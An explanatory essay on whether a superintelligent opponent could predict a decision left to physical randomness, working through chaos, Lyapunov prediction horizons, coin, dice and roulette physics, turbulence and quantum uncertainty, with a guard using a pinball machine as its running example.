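# Could a superintelligent agent predict a person who lets physical randomness decide?

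## The thought experiment and what it means to predict a choice

A person who wants to keep an opponent from predicting a decision can base it on a physical process, such as how a coin lands or whether a radioactive atom decays in the next minute. The method is old and works well against human opponents, but it is less obvious whether it would work against an opponent of unlimited intelligence. The answer depends partly on physics, since some facts about a process may be impossible to know until it has run, and partly on how much the opponent needs to know to achieve its goal. The question arises in debates about artificial intelligence, where people often assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine could foresee what humans will do and plan around it.

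In the thought experiment, a guard is responsible for two sites, one to the north and one to the south, but can be at only one of them tonight. Her opponent wants to strike the site she leaves open and has to commit its forces before it can see where she has gone. If she chooses by weighing up the options, the opponent can use her past decisions and temperament to work through the same reasoning and reach the same conclusion. So at dusk she launches a ball into a pinball machine and keeps her hands off the flippers. If the ball leaves the table on the left, she goes north, and if it leaves on the right, she goes south. The opponent may know all of this, including the make of the machine, and still need to know where the ball will come out.

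### Laplace's intelligence and a superintelligence

The belief that enough intelligence could predict even a choice left to physical randomness is at least two centuries old. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that knows, at a single instant, every force in nature and the situation of every body, and is vast enough to analyse all this information. To it "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Laplace thought that astronomy gave people a feeble idea of such a mind, but that they would remain infinitely far from it.

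Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, question the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. One reason they list for believing it is the idea that the world is predictable, and they quote Laplace's passage as the most famous description of that idea. They use "superintelligence" to mean something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or with arbitrarily large computing power, memory and bandwidth, that is still subject to the physical laws of our universe. Other writers use the word for much less capable systems. The strong sense suits the guard's problem because if such a mind cannot work something out, neither can a lesser mind with the same information.

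Laplace grants his imagined intelligence the exact state of the world, but a superintelligence would have to measure it. Thinking can improve an instrument and extract more from its readings, but it can't supply digits that the instrument never recorded. For many purposes, the missing digits hardly matter. An astronomer who has a planet's position slightly wrong will predict next month's position slightly wrong. The digits matter a great deal for a chaotic process, which follows fixed laws but in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson reply to Laplace that, even if exact knowledge of the starting state would yield an exact forecast, approximate knowledge does not yield an approximate forecast for long. They take no position on whether the world is deterministic, and their argument doesn't depend on it.

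Heninger and Johnson accept that a machine could far outdo people at many tasks, but they claim that some tasks have a low limit on how well anyone can do them. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a companion page from AI Impacts, the research group that published their essay, illustrates this with games. Almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so greater intelligence brings no advantage. Chess leaves much more room for improvement, and the best machine has been stronger than the best human since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times on its way back to the flippers. A machine could still beat a human player, but only by reacting faster or by steering the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. The thought experiment requires the guard to leave the flippers alone because where a played ball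 ends up depends on the player's skill and habits, which an opponent can study.

Heninger and Johnson were more interested in brains than in pinball machines. They think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate, but they consider it unsettled whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic uncertainty enough to affect behaviour. A guard who uses an external device does not depend on the answer. A reader proposed using such a device in the online discussion of their essay, noting that an agent can make itself reliably unpredictable by basing its decisions on good randomness that it trusts its opponent not to influence. In a deterministic universe, the reader suggested, the last digits of an isolated and highly chaotic system might do. The isolation matters because an opponent that could both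 measure the ball finely and nudge it could exploit its sensitivity to send it left or right with a very small push.

### What there is to predict

"Predicting the guard" can mean knowing her act (she will be in the north tonight), the odds (for example, that the machine sends the ball left on half of all runs), or her policy (she is the kind of guard who would consult a pinball machine). An opponent can know the odds and the policy perfectly and still predict the act no better than a coin toss would.

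An opponent with a replica of the machine could easily learn its odds. A million runs would give the share of left exits to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Knowing that share would help it predict tonight's run only as much as climate averages help a farmer predict the weather on a given day next spring. Heninger and Johnson also use the weather as an example, noting that detailed simulations of the atmosphere are useful for about ten days, and that beyond that a forecaster does better by guessing from the historical record of the place. They add that in more complicated kinds of chaos the statistics also change unpredictably, so even the odds can't be known. A plain pinball table is probably not of that kind, so the guard would be prudent to assume that the opponent knows its odds exactly.

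The guard should probably assume that her opponent also knows her policy. The opponent could learn it without any physics, by looking at her past conduct or at the machine in the guardhouse. Sometimes knowing the policy is enough, as it can be in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box with money or leaves it empty according to what it expects a person to do. The guard's opponent needs to know more, because it has to pick a site.

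Whether the opponent could find out the act depends on why it doesn't already know. Suppose the guard tossed a coin an hour ago and left it under a cup. The opponent is uncertain which face is up, but could find out by looking. Suppose instead that she goes north if a particular radioactive atom decays within the next minute. Quantum theory gives only a probability for the decay, and on the usual reading of the theory, there is no fact about the outcome before the minute is up for even the best-informed opponent to discover. Physicists call this quantum randomness.

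Pinball is harder to classify than the coin or the atom. The ball obeys fixed laws, and *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an essay that disputes how much the limits on prediction would protect humanity, rightly points out that chaos can make a system unpredictable without true randomness, because small differences grow. Heninger and Johnson list where those differences come from. Instruments have finite precision, numerical methods introduce errors, theories hold only where someone has tested them, and unmodeled outside forces act on the ball. Thermal and quantum effects add further uncertainty. A cleverer opponent could reduce several of these and so predict a little further ahead, but it could not reduce the uncertainty that follows from Heisenberg's principle, according to which a body never has a perfectly sharp position and a perfectly sharp momentum together. If that uncertainty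 grows large enough to decide the exit before the ball gets there, the pinball machine is random in the same way as the atom. Otherwise, the exit is already settled and merely hidden, like a coin under a cup.

The guard's safety tonight depends on what the opponent can find out before it has to move. A coin under a cup would serve her as well as the atom if the opponent could not enter or see into the room. With the coin, though, she would be relying on the walls and the lock, and a superintelligence may be able to open the lock.

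### Guessing probability and bits

An opponent may know something about the act without knowing it for certain, so it helps to have a measure. The guessing probability, *p*, is the chance that the best possible guess, made with all the information the predictor has, is right. With two sites to choose from, *p* never falls below 0.5, because for any odds at least one of the two guesses is right half the time or more. The same quantity in bits is

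H = −log₂(*p*)

and the result is the number of fair coin tosses that would be equally hard to call. Certainty gives *p* = 1 and H = 0. A fair coin that nobody can foresee gives *p* = 0.5 and H = 1 bit, which is the most that any choice between two options can have.

Suppose the opponent now has cameras above the coin that record its spin as it leaves the guard's thumb, and the opponent predicts 60% of tosses correctly. Then *p* = 0.6 and H = −log₂(0.6), or about 0.74 bits. The coin still lands heads on half of all tosses. Only the opponent's information has changed, so counting heads and tails alone can't show the guard how well her random source protects her.

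The 60% is an average, which can also mislead her. The cameras might give a faint hint about every toss, or they might reveal one toss in five completely and nothing about the others, which also averages 60% (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6). In the second case, an opponent free to choose its night would wait for a toss the cameras had revealed, and the guard would have no protection that night.

The guessing probability is a better guide here than Claude Shannon's entropy, the usual measure of information, because the opponent gets one guess a night and will make its best one. Shannon's formula averages over the possible outcomes and gives 0.97 bits for a 60–40 split, which makes the watched coin look almost as unpredictable as a fair one. The bits calculated from the guessing probability add up over independent nights. The chance of calling ten fair tosses in a row is 1 in 1,024, and with the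 cameras it rises to about 1 in 165.

The guard needs only one random bit a night. *There's no cheating this random number generator*, in Science News, describes a system that measures the polarization of photons (the orientation of their electromagnetic field) 15 million times in about a minute and turns the results into 512 certified random bits. If the guard alone had those bits, they would last her 512 nights. However, the system is a public beacon that publishes its numbers for anyone to use. The chance of guessing all 512 bits before publication is about 1 in 10¹⁵⁴, but an opponent that reads them afterwards can predict them with *p* = 1. The guard would have to use the numbers before they were published or find a private source.

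### From noise to consequence

The guard therefore needs more than a good random source. Several steps connect the jostling of molecules to what happens to the two sites, and each has to work.

The chain begins with noise, a disturbance in the ball or its surroundings that the opponent cannot fully know. The bounces must then amplify that disturbance enough to decide the exit before the ball leaves the table. If the ball drops out after two bounces, the disturbance has grown very little, and an opponent with a fast camera could predict the exit. AI Impacts estimates that after 12 bounces, an atom-sized error has grown as large as the disks that the ball strikes.

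Somebody then has to read the result. If the ball lodges on the divider and the guard rules that it was "more or less left", she is using her own judgement again, which the opponent can predict. In another online discussion of predictors, one participant described a homemade random source that takes some care over the reading. The user connects a voltmeter across a hot resistor and reads the fourth decimal place, but only if that place lies just beyond the digits that visibly vary. The first reading sets how many readings to wait for a second, the second sets how many seconds to wait for a third, and the third is the random number. The participant would also pick the voltmeter by its rank in a web search, draw the resistor from the middle of a bin and hit it with a hammer. These extra steps would add little against an opponent that watches them. The protection comes from the noise in the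 last digit, and a single reading would be enough if the opponent cannot foresee that noise.

The rule from result to act is simple but easily spoiled, so the guard has to fix it before the run and then obey it. Suppose she secretly prefers the north and allows herself one more run whenever the ball comes out on the right. The ball is as unpredictable as before, but she now goes north three times in four. An opponent that knows her weakness has a guessing probability of 0.75, which leaves her 0.42 bits.

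The result has to stay secret from the moment the ball leaves the table until the opponent can no longer change its plan. With a microphone in the guardhouse or a clear view of the road north, the opponent could wait and observe the result instead of predicting it.

Finally, the consequences have to depend on the act. Randomizing protects the guard only because the opponent must choose one site and can choose wrongly. If it has enough forces for both sites, or can persuade her superiors to send her home, it can take what it wants without learning where the ball came out.

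## How a chaotic process magnifies small errors

How far ahead the guard's opponent can predict the pinball's path depends on how precisely it can measure the ball and how fast the remaining error grows. In a chaotic process, small errors grow exponentially, so better instruments extend the prediction only a little. An opponent with a good camera could predict at least some of the devices people treat as random, such as coins, dice and roulette wheels, because those devices stop before a small error has grown very much.

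### The prediction horizon

Imagine two copies of a chaotic process that start almost alike. One is the real process, and the other is the opponent's best reconstruction of it, so the initial gap between them, δ, is the opponent's measuring error. The gap grows like money at compound interest, by the same factor on average in every equal stretch of time. After a time *t* it has become roughly

δ(*t*) ≈ δ e^(λ*t*)

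Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearly identical states of a chaotic process move apart. The forecast fails once the gap reaches some size Δ that matters to the forecaster, such as the distance between a ball that goes left and one that goes right. Setting the right-hand side equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon, which Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, write in the same form:

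*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose that λ is 1 per second and that the forecast fails when the error reaches 1 centimetre. An opponent that measures to a micrometre can predict 9.2 seconds ahead. Measuring to a nanometre, a thousand times more precisely, extends this to 16.1 seconds, and another thousandfold improvement extends it to 23.0 seconds. Each thousandfold improvement adds 6.9 seconds, because ln 1,000 is 6.9, however precise the instrument already was. To double the 9.2 seconds, the opponent would have to measure to the width of an atom. Doubling the horizon again, to 36.8 seconds, would require an error of 10⁻¹⁸ metres, less than a thousandth of the width of a proton.

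The time 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) notes that cutting the initial error by this factor extends the prediction horizon by one Lyapunov time, so ordinary chaos sets no limit in principle on how far ahead one can predict. The limit is practical, because the initial precision required grows exponentially with the horizon.

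In the formula, λ depends on the process, Δ on the forecaster's question, and δ on the instrument. No term represents the forecaster's intelligence. A superintelligence with a better instrument than people can build would still extend its forecast by 6.9 Lyapunov times for every thousandfold reduction in δ.

The formula uses the Lyapunov exponent, which is an average. A particular run may amplify errors more slowly for a while, so an opponent could predict further ahead on some nights than on others. Valadão and colleagues also stress that the formula requires both δ and Δ to be small. In a process with a single characteristic size, this means the gap must stay well below the full range of the motion. A pinball meets that condition until roughly the last bounce before the forecast fails, but turbulent air does not, because it has eddies of every size.

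### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) uses school geometry to derive the 12-bounce estimate for pinball. He keeps only the three round disks near the top of the table and places them in a triangle. He assumes that the table is flat and frictionless and that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the shortest distance *L* between two disks is 5 centimetres.

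Consider two possible paths of the ball that run parallel towards a disk, a tiny distance d*b* apart. A path that is off-centre by *b* strikes the disk at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ. The two paths therefore strike at angles that differ by

dθ = d*b* / (*R* cos θ)

Because the disk is round, its surface faces slightly different directions at the two points of contact. The ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the two outgoing paths diverge by 2dθ, twice the difference between those directions. The paths travel at least the distance *L* to the next disk, so they are at least 2*L*dθ apart when they reach it. Since cos θ is never greater than 1, the new error is at least 2*L*/*R* times the old one, which is a factor of 5 with Heninger's numbers.

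An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, then grows at least as follows.

| Bounces | Error in the ball's path |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 nanometres |
| 4 | 63 nanometres |
| 8 | 0.04 millimetres |
| 10 | 1 millimetre |
| 11 | 5 millimetres |
| 12 | 2.4 centimetres |

The error stays smaller than the width of most human hairs for the first eight bounces. After 12, it exceeds the radius of a disk, so if one path hits a disk in the centre, the other misses it. At a metre per second, with 5 centimetres between bounces, 12 bounces take 0.6 seconds.

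In the horizon formula, λ is at least ln 5, or 1.6 per bounce. At that rate, a thousandfold better measurement extends the forecast by 4.3 bounces. If a forecast fails at an error of 2 centimetres, an opponent that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after about 3 bounces. One that locates it to a tenth of a micrometre can track it for between 7 and 8 bounces, and one with atomic precision for nearly 12. Heninger likewise expects that a superintelligence with sharper cameras and more exact tables might out-predict people after 8 bounces, but that it would then reach the limit of prediction. He takes an atom's width as the smallest possible measurement error because of Heisenberg's principle.

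Heninger's factor of 5 is deliberately low. He ignores errors in the ball's velocity, and glancing hits amplify errors more than head-on ones. However, he also treats the ball as a point, and a real ball's size helps the opponent. A real pinball is about 2.7 centimetres across, which makes each disk effectively wider and each hop shorter. Repeated head-on bounces between two disks would then multiply the error by about 3 each, and an atom-sized error would need about 17 bounces to reach 2 centimetres. The estimate of 12 bounces is therefore not exact for any real machine, but the correction is small because the number of bounces depends only on the logarithm of the amplification factor. The guard can easily allow for an error of a few bounces.

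She does have to make sure the ball bounces enough times. A ball may slip out from between three disks after two or three hits, so a table with many pins would work better. She could also decide beforehand to ignore any run with fewer than 20 bounces, whichever side the ball came out on. Unlike rerunning when she dislikes the result, this rule does not favour either site.

Only the bounces after the opponent's last chance to measure the ball and act on the result protect the guard. If the opponent can measure the ball again at the fifteenth bounce and still redirect its forces, it has only five bounces left to predict, and its original error no longer matters. The guard therefore needs the opponent to commit its forces early, or she needs to start the ball late.

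### Coins, and the thumb that tosses them

A coin in the air has nothing to match the disks. Mahadevan and Yong, in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, describe an analysis that the mathematician Joseph Keller published in 1986. Keller's coin has no thickness, spins end over end, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing. Its fate depends on its upward speed *u* and its rate of spin ω. Gravity, *g*, brings it back to the height of the hand after a time 2*u*/*g*, during which it has turned through an angle of 2*u*ω/*g*. The coin shows its starting face if this angle is within a quarter turn of a whole number of turns. For a coin that starts heads up, the boundaries between heads and tails therefore lie at

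ω = (2*n* ± ½) π*g* / 2*u*

where *n* is a whole number.

Suppose the guard's coin leaves her thumb at 2.45 metres per second and makes 20 turns a second. It spends half a second in the air, turns ten times and lands with the same face up as when it started. To land with the other face up, it would have to make fewer than 9.75 turns or more than 10.25. An opponent that knows the flight time can therefore predict this toss by measuring the spin to within 2.5%.

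Greater precision also helps much more in predicting a coin toss than in predicting pinball. An error in the spin grows only in proportion to time, so a coin in flight has a Lyapunov exponent of zero. An opponent that measured a thousand times more precisely could predict a toss with a thousand times as many turns. Keller proved that his coin becomes perfectly fair only as its speed and spin approach infinity. In that limit, the strips of launches that give heads and tails become so narrow that any spread of launches covers both equally.

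The randomness in an ordinary toss therefore comes from the person. The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a mechanical coin flipper, and Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reports that a coin launched exactly the same way landed exactly the same way. People can't repeat a launch that closely. A colleague across the room can't predict the guard's toss because neither of them knows what the guard's thumb will do, but a camera filming the launch can supply most of the missing information.

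Even without a camera, an opponent that knows which face was up at the start has a slight advantage. Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery extended Keller's analysis to coins that wobble as they spin. A line drawn straight out of the coin's face sweeps around a circle during the flight, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains that this circle usually tilts towards the starting side. The coin therefore spends more of its flight with that side up and lands that way up more often. The three researchers used measurements of real tosses to estimate the chance of landing with the starting side up at about 51%. Su's *Are Coins Fair?* estimates that telling 51% from 50% with any confidence would take about 250,000 tosses.

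*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of 350,757 coin tosses. Forty-eight people tossed 44 kinds of coin, many of them in sessions of up to 12 hours. They tossed in sequences of about 100, chose the starting side for the first toss of each sequence at random, caught the coin by hand and filmed themselves. The coins landed on the side they started on 178,079 times, or 50.8% of the time (95% interval 50.6% to 50.9%). Heads came up on 50.0% of tosses.

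Individual same-side rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%, although the person with the highest rate contributed only 2,800 tosses. The bias shrank as people tossed more. The estimated same-side rate was 51.5% at the start, and Bartoš and colleagues suggest that about 10,000 tosses might nearly eliminate the bias. They can't tell whether practice made the tosses less wobbly or whether tiredness played a part. The participants knew the hypothesis, so they could have influenced the results deliberately or unconsciously, though the researchers think this unlikely. Without the four people with the strongest bias, the same-side rate was still 50.6%.

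A guessing probability of 0.508 leaves the guard 0.98 bits of randomness out of a possible 1. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that someone who bet a dollar on each of 1,000 tosses, knowing the starting side, would win about 19 dollars. They advise people to conceal that side when the stakes are high, which the guard can easily do. Hiding the launch from a superintelligence's cameras would be harder, and she could lose nearly the whole bit if they recorded it.

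### Dice and the number of bounces

A coin that lands on a hard floor behaves more like the pinball, because each impact can magnify a small difference. *How Chaotic (or Random) Is the Dice Throw?* (Strzalko, Grabski and colleagues, 2011) studies this with mechanical models of coins and dice. It points out that a real coin loses energy at every impact and usually bounces fewer than ten times, so the chaos has little time to develop. The simulated dice were also more likely to land on the face that started lowest. The faces became equally likely only with a great deal of spin and many more bounces than a hand throw allows.

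*Windows of predictability in dice motion* (Dimitriadis, 2013) cites an automated experiment with 26,306 rolls of 12 dice, in which the faces came up about equally often. The earlier results can still be true, because a machine that starts its dice in varying positions will spread the advantage from each starting position over all the faces without removing it.

Strzalko and colleagues conclude that a die throw is predictable in the weak sense that almost every launch has some margin of error, perhaps extremely small, within which every other launch produces the same face. Kapitaniak (2012) makes the same point about coins in *Randomness of the tossed coin*. If the coin doesn't bounce, smooth boundaries separate the launches that give heads from those that give tails, and one can always predict the outcome by measuring the launch precisely enough. Each bounce makes the boundaries more intricate,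 but some measurement would still be precise enough unless the coin bounced infinitely many times.

By that definition, 12 bounces of an ideal pinball are predictable too. But a finite number of bounces is enough for the guard if predicting the result requires more precision than her opponent can achieve. A short toss differs from a long chaotic run in how much it amplifies errors before she reads the result. If the total amplification exceeds Δ/δ, the opponent can no longer predict the outcome. A coin caught in the hand amplifies errors far less than that. A die that bounces several times may be unpredictable with an ordinary camera but predictable with a much better one, so the guard would be unwise to rely on it.

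### Roulette

Roulette has a smooth stage followed by a rough one. The croupier spins a wheel with 37 numbered pockets and sends a ball around a fixed rim in the opposite direction. The ball slows down, leaves the rim, hits one of several metal deflectors and bounces into a pocket. Casinos traditionally accept bets for some time after the ball starts moving, so a gambler can watch it before betting. The guard has to deny her opponent a similar chance to observe the process before acting.

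In *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, Small and Tse (2012) based their prediction on the smooth stage of the ball's motion. On a level table the ball always leaves the rim at the same speed, so a gambler who measures its speed and its rate of slowing can calculate when it will leave. The wheel's position at that moment determines which pockets will be underneath. The error in this prediction grows in proportion to the measurement errors, or at worst to their square, and never exponentially. Small and Tse treated the ball's motion after it struck the deflectors as random.

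In their simplest experiment, they timed the ball and the wheel by hand as each passed a fixed point. They predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 trials. At casino odds, that would be an 18% profit on the bets, while random bets lose 2.7% on average. But 22 trials is a very small sample, and chance alone would have given about 11 successes. They calculated that random guesses would do at least this well almost 15% of the time.

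They also mounted a camera above a casino-grade wheel, filmed it at about 90 frames a second and compared 700 predictions with the results. The ball landed in the predicted pocket more often than expected by chance, a result significant at the 99% level, but for 30 of the 37 pockets the frequencies looked random even by a looser test. The deflectors and the ridges between the pockets had destroyed most of the information from the smooth stage. A tilted table preserves more of it, because the ball tends to leave the rim on one side. Small and Tse report that the mathematician Edward Thorp found enough tilt in about a third of the Las Vegas wheels he studied, and that he claimed an expected gain of 15%, or 44% with a pocket-sized computer.

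If the guard had to use a roulette wheel, going north on red would be safer than going north whenever the ball stops in a certain half of the wheel, which is what Small and Tse tried to predict. Red and black alternate around the wheel, so an opponent would need to predict the resting place to within a single pocket, which makes Δ smaller in the horizon formula. On the smooth part of the run, an eighteenfold reduction in Δ requires eighteen times the precision, whereas in a fully chaotic process it would shorten the opponent's forecast horizon by only about three Lyapunov times.

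### What a better model can add

Small and Tse call their model extremely simple, and a more detailed one might predict more of the rattle. Forecasts of chaotic processes often fail because the model is wrong, well before the measuring error has grown enough to ruin them. One way to improve the model is machine learning. A neural network can learn how one state leads to the next from records of past behaviour instead of from equations.

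The approach is older than today's networks. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched weather records for analogues, pairs of moments when the atmosphere was in nearly the same state, and compared how the two developed afterwards. Small and Tse recount that the physicist Doyne Farmer, who had taken a computer hidden in a shoe into Las Vegas casinos for a roulette project, later co-wrote a landmark paper on predicting chaotic records and said the project had inspired it.

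A learned model can extend a forecast toward the horizon but not beyond it. Suppose that two starting positions of the pinball are too close together for the opponent's instruments to tell apart, but one leads to the left exit and the other to the right. The opponent gets the same readings in both cases, so whatever method it uses, it must give the same answer, which will be wrong in one of them. At best, it can state the odds of each exit.

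If a learned forecaster stays accurate for longer than an older method, it must have a better model or better knowledge of the starting state. A network that uses a long series of past measurements may estimate the present state more accurately than a method that uses only the latest one, which reduces δ without any new instrument. The ten days that Heninger and Johnson give for useful weather simulations probably reflect both imperfect models and imperfect observations, so better forecasting could extend them without breaking any limit.

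Tests on simulated chaos can overstate how far ahead a real process can be predicted. A computer typically stores numbers to about 16 digits, so a forecaster that receives the simulation's exact starting numbers could predict up to about 37 Lyapunov times ahead. If an instrument measures a real process to three digits, the limit is about 7. Success at 20 Lyapunov times in the simulation would show that the network had learned the dynamics very well, but it would not mean that an opponent starting from a photograph of the ball could predict that far.

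### Turbulence and a horizon that may not move

According to the horizon formula, the opponent could predict arbitrarily far ahead if the initial error were small enough. Turbulence may make this impossible. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that in some fluids two almost identical states would, within a finite time, become as different as two states picked at random, and that this time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Valadão and colleagues quote this passage and remark that it contradicts the very essence of the formula.

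The explanation lies in the eddies. A turbulent flow contains large eddies with smaller ones inside them, and the smaller ones turn over faster. If the largest have size *L* and take a time *T* to turn over, those of size ℓ take about *T*(ℓ/*L*)^(2/3), so halving the size cuts the time to 63%. An error in the small eddies spoils the eddies twice their size within roughly one turnover, then spoils the next size up, and so on. Even an error that begins in infinitely small eddies therefore reaches the largest after a time of about

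*T* (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7 *T*

The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite total. Each time an opponent improves its instruments enough to follow eddies half the previous size, it adds one more term, which is smaller than the last. Equal improvements in precision therefore add less and less prediction time in turbulence, whereas in pinball they always add the same amount.

*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* puts the idea in general form. In ordinary chaos, the growth rate of a small error is always λ. Suppose instead that the rate rises as the error shrinks, as *a*/δ^*s*, where *a* and *s* are positive constants. The time for an error to grow from δ to Δ is then

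*t* = (Δ^*s* − δ^*s*) / (*as*)

As δ approaches zero, this time approaches Δ^*s*/(*as*) and goes no higher.

Simulations and laboratory measurements both give the idea some support. *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations* (2022) reports simulations of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow. As the grid became finer, the Lyapunov exponent rose without levelling off, which limited how far ahead forecasts could reach when their initial error shrank with the grid spacing. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) applies Lorenz's method to velocities measured in an experimental flow. In its data, the error is at first proportional to the initial error but later no longer depends on it.

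Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, asked whether the random thermal motion of molecules is enough to start the process. They used a simplified model because direct simulations of turbulence with molecular noise were still very far from the conditions of the lower atmosphere. The model has one number for the velocity at each size in a series, where every size is half the previous one. They ran it many times from the same starting state, changing only the thermal noise.

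The runs drifted apart in the smallest eddies first, and the differences then spread to larger and larger ones. At the eddy size examined most closely, the final differences were 10,000 to 100,000 times greater than the noise could have caused directly. The strength of the noise hardly affected how long the differences took to reach eddies of a given size. With the figures that Bandak and colleagues use for air near the ground, their formula gives about 2 seconds for eddies of 10 centimetres, 10 seconds for a metre and 17 minutes for a kilometre. Only the odds of different outcomes stayed predictable, because the range of outcomes settled into a stable pattern.

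A single Lyapunov exponent is a poor measure of how long such a flow stays predictable. Valadão and colleagues estimate that errors in the smallest eddies of that same air would grow by a factor of 2.7 about 50 times a second, yet the largest eddies stay predictable for minutes. By the same estimate, to follow the smallest eddies for just one turnover of the largest, about five minutes, the opponent would need an initial error whose decimal expansion began with more than 6,500 zeros. Greater precision might in principle still extend the prediction horizon in a real fluid, because friction smooths out the very smallest eddies and the ordinary formula applies again below that size. But molecular noise is vastly larger than the error the opponent would need.

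Nobody has proved that the full equations behave as the simplified model does. Bandak and colleagues present their result as conditional on the two behaving alike, and they started their runs from specially chosen rough states. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* suggests that anyone who proves or disproves a finite horizon for the Navier–Stokes equations should submit the answer for one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prizes.

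If the result holds, the guard could replace her pinball machine with a feather dropped into a windy yard. Measuring the wind more finely would help her opponent almost not at all, as long as it could not also know how the air molecules were about to move. The simulations have this condition built in, because their thermal noise is purely random.

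## Whether the remaining uncertainty could be removed in principle

Chaos protects the guard only while her opponent doesn't know the exact state of the ball, so her safety depends on what prevents a superintelligence from learning it. A better-equipped opponent could measure some of the unknowns, such as vibrations in the floor. Quantum uncertainty seems impossible to remove even in principle, unless quantum theory leaves out something that a cleverer opponent could discover.

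### Heat and outside disturbances

To forecast the ball, the opponent has to know every force on it, including the guard's gravity. If she weighs 70 kilograms and stands a metre from the table, she pulls the ball about 6 × 10⁻¹² metres off course while it crosses the 5 centimetres between two disks. Errors grow about fivefold with each bounce, so an opponent that left her out of its model could no longer predict the ball's path after about 14 bounces. But the opponent could measure where she stands and include her in the model, along with the traffic outside.

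Heat is harder to account for because air molecules strike the ball from all sides and their impacts never quite cancel. By a rough estimate, they shift a standard 80-gram pinball at room temperature by 10⁻¹⁴ metres between one disk and the next, and this shift grows to 2 centimetres after about 17 bounces. In classical physics, even this noise is only information the predictor lacks, and a mind with unlimited memory could track every molecule if it could measure them all. Whether that is possible in the real world depends on quantum mechanics.

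### How small the quantum floor is

For a body of mass *m*, Heisenberg's principle ties the uncertainty in its position, Δ*x*, to the uncertainty in its velocity, Δ*v*:

Δ*x* Δ*v* ≥ ħ / 2*m*

where ħ is a constant of nature, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The floor that Heninger uses, the width of an atom, would make sense for an electron. Confining one that tightly leaves its speed uncertain by nearly 600 kilometres per second. But the mass is in the denominator, and a pinball is enormously heavier. If the opponent knew the position of its centre to within an atom's width, the uncertainty in its speed could be so small that the ball would take about half a million years to drift by another atom's width. Gravitational-wave detectors already register movements of heavy mirrors that are far smaller than an atom.

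The real floor comes from a compromise. The more sharply the opponent fixes the ball's position, the less certain its sideways velocity becomes, and the further it may drift before it reaches the next disk. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, work out the best compromise for colliding balls. If a ball of mass *m* travels a distance *l* at speed *v* between collisions, the smallest uncertainty in where it strikes is

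Δ*b* = 2 √(ħ*l* / *mv*)

For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second between disks 5 centimetres apart, this gives 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, about a hundredth of the width of a proton. If an error of that size grows fivefold with each bounce, Heninger's rate, it reaches 2 centimetres after about 22 bounces instead of 12.

Heninger's conclusion still holds after the correction because the error grows exponentially. The true minimum error is about six million times smaller than an atom, but this lets the opponent predict fewer than ten more bounces, or about half a second. Heninger is wrong, though, that no intelligence could predict the ball beyond the twelfth bounce. With ideal instruments and the air removed, a superintelligence might predict it to about the twenty-second, but better instruments would not extend the prediction further.

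If the guard wants quantum uncertainty to decide the exit, though, she should ignore runs of fewer than 40 bounces rather than 20. Given the ball's size, each head-on bounce may multiply an error by only about 3, in which case the minimum quantum uncertainty would take about 32 bounces to matter.

In an appendix, Heninger considers whether the opponent could do better by treating the ball as a quantum object from the start. Quantum theory describes the ball by a wave, which begins as a narrow packet. The middle of the packet follows the path that classical physics predicts, while its width grows at the same rate as an error in a classical prediction. A bounce or two after the packet has grown as wide as a disk, the wave extends over almost the whole table. Even if the opponent knew this wave perfectly, they would know only the odds of finding the ball at each place.

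### Quantum noise in air, billiards and coins

Albrecht and Phillips apply the same calculation to other collisions. They multiply the uncertainty by 1 + 2*l*/*r* at each collision, where *l* is the distance between collisions and *r* is the radius of the ball, and count the collisions until the uncertainty is as large as the radius. At that point, quantum uncertainty determines which ball takes part in the next collision. In a game of billiards with a metre between collisions, each collision multiplies the uncertainty by about 70, so this takes 8 collisions. For bumper cars, it takes 25.

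In air, the calculation breaks down because quantum uncertainty dominates before the first collision. By the time a nitrogen molecule reaches its next neighbour, its position is uncertain by about 18 times its own radius. That flight lasts only about a nanosecond, so even a perfect record of the air around the pinball would be useless almost at once. In water, too, quantum uncertainty dominates in less than one collision. If this is right, the jostling of the pinball by the air is also quantum noise, and the opponent could no more predict it than a radioactive decay. In an ordinary room, the ball would then become unpredictable in principle after about 17 bounces.

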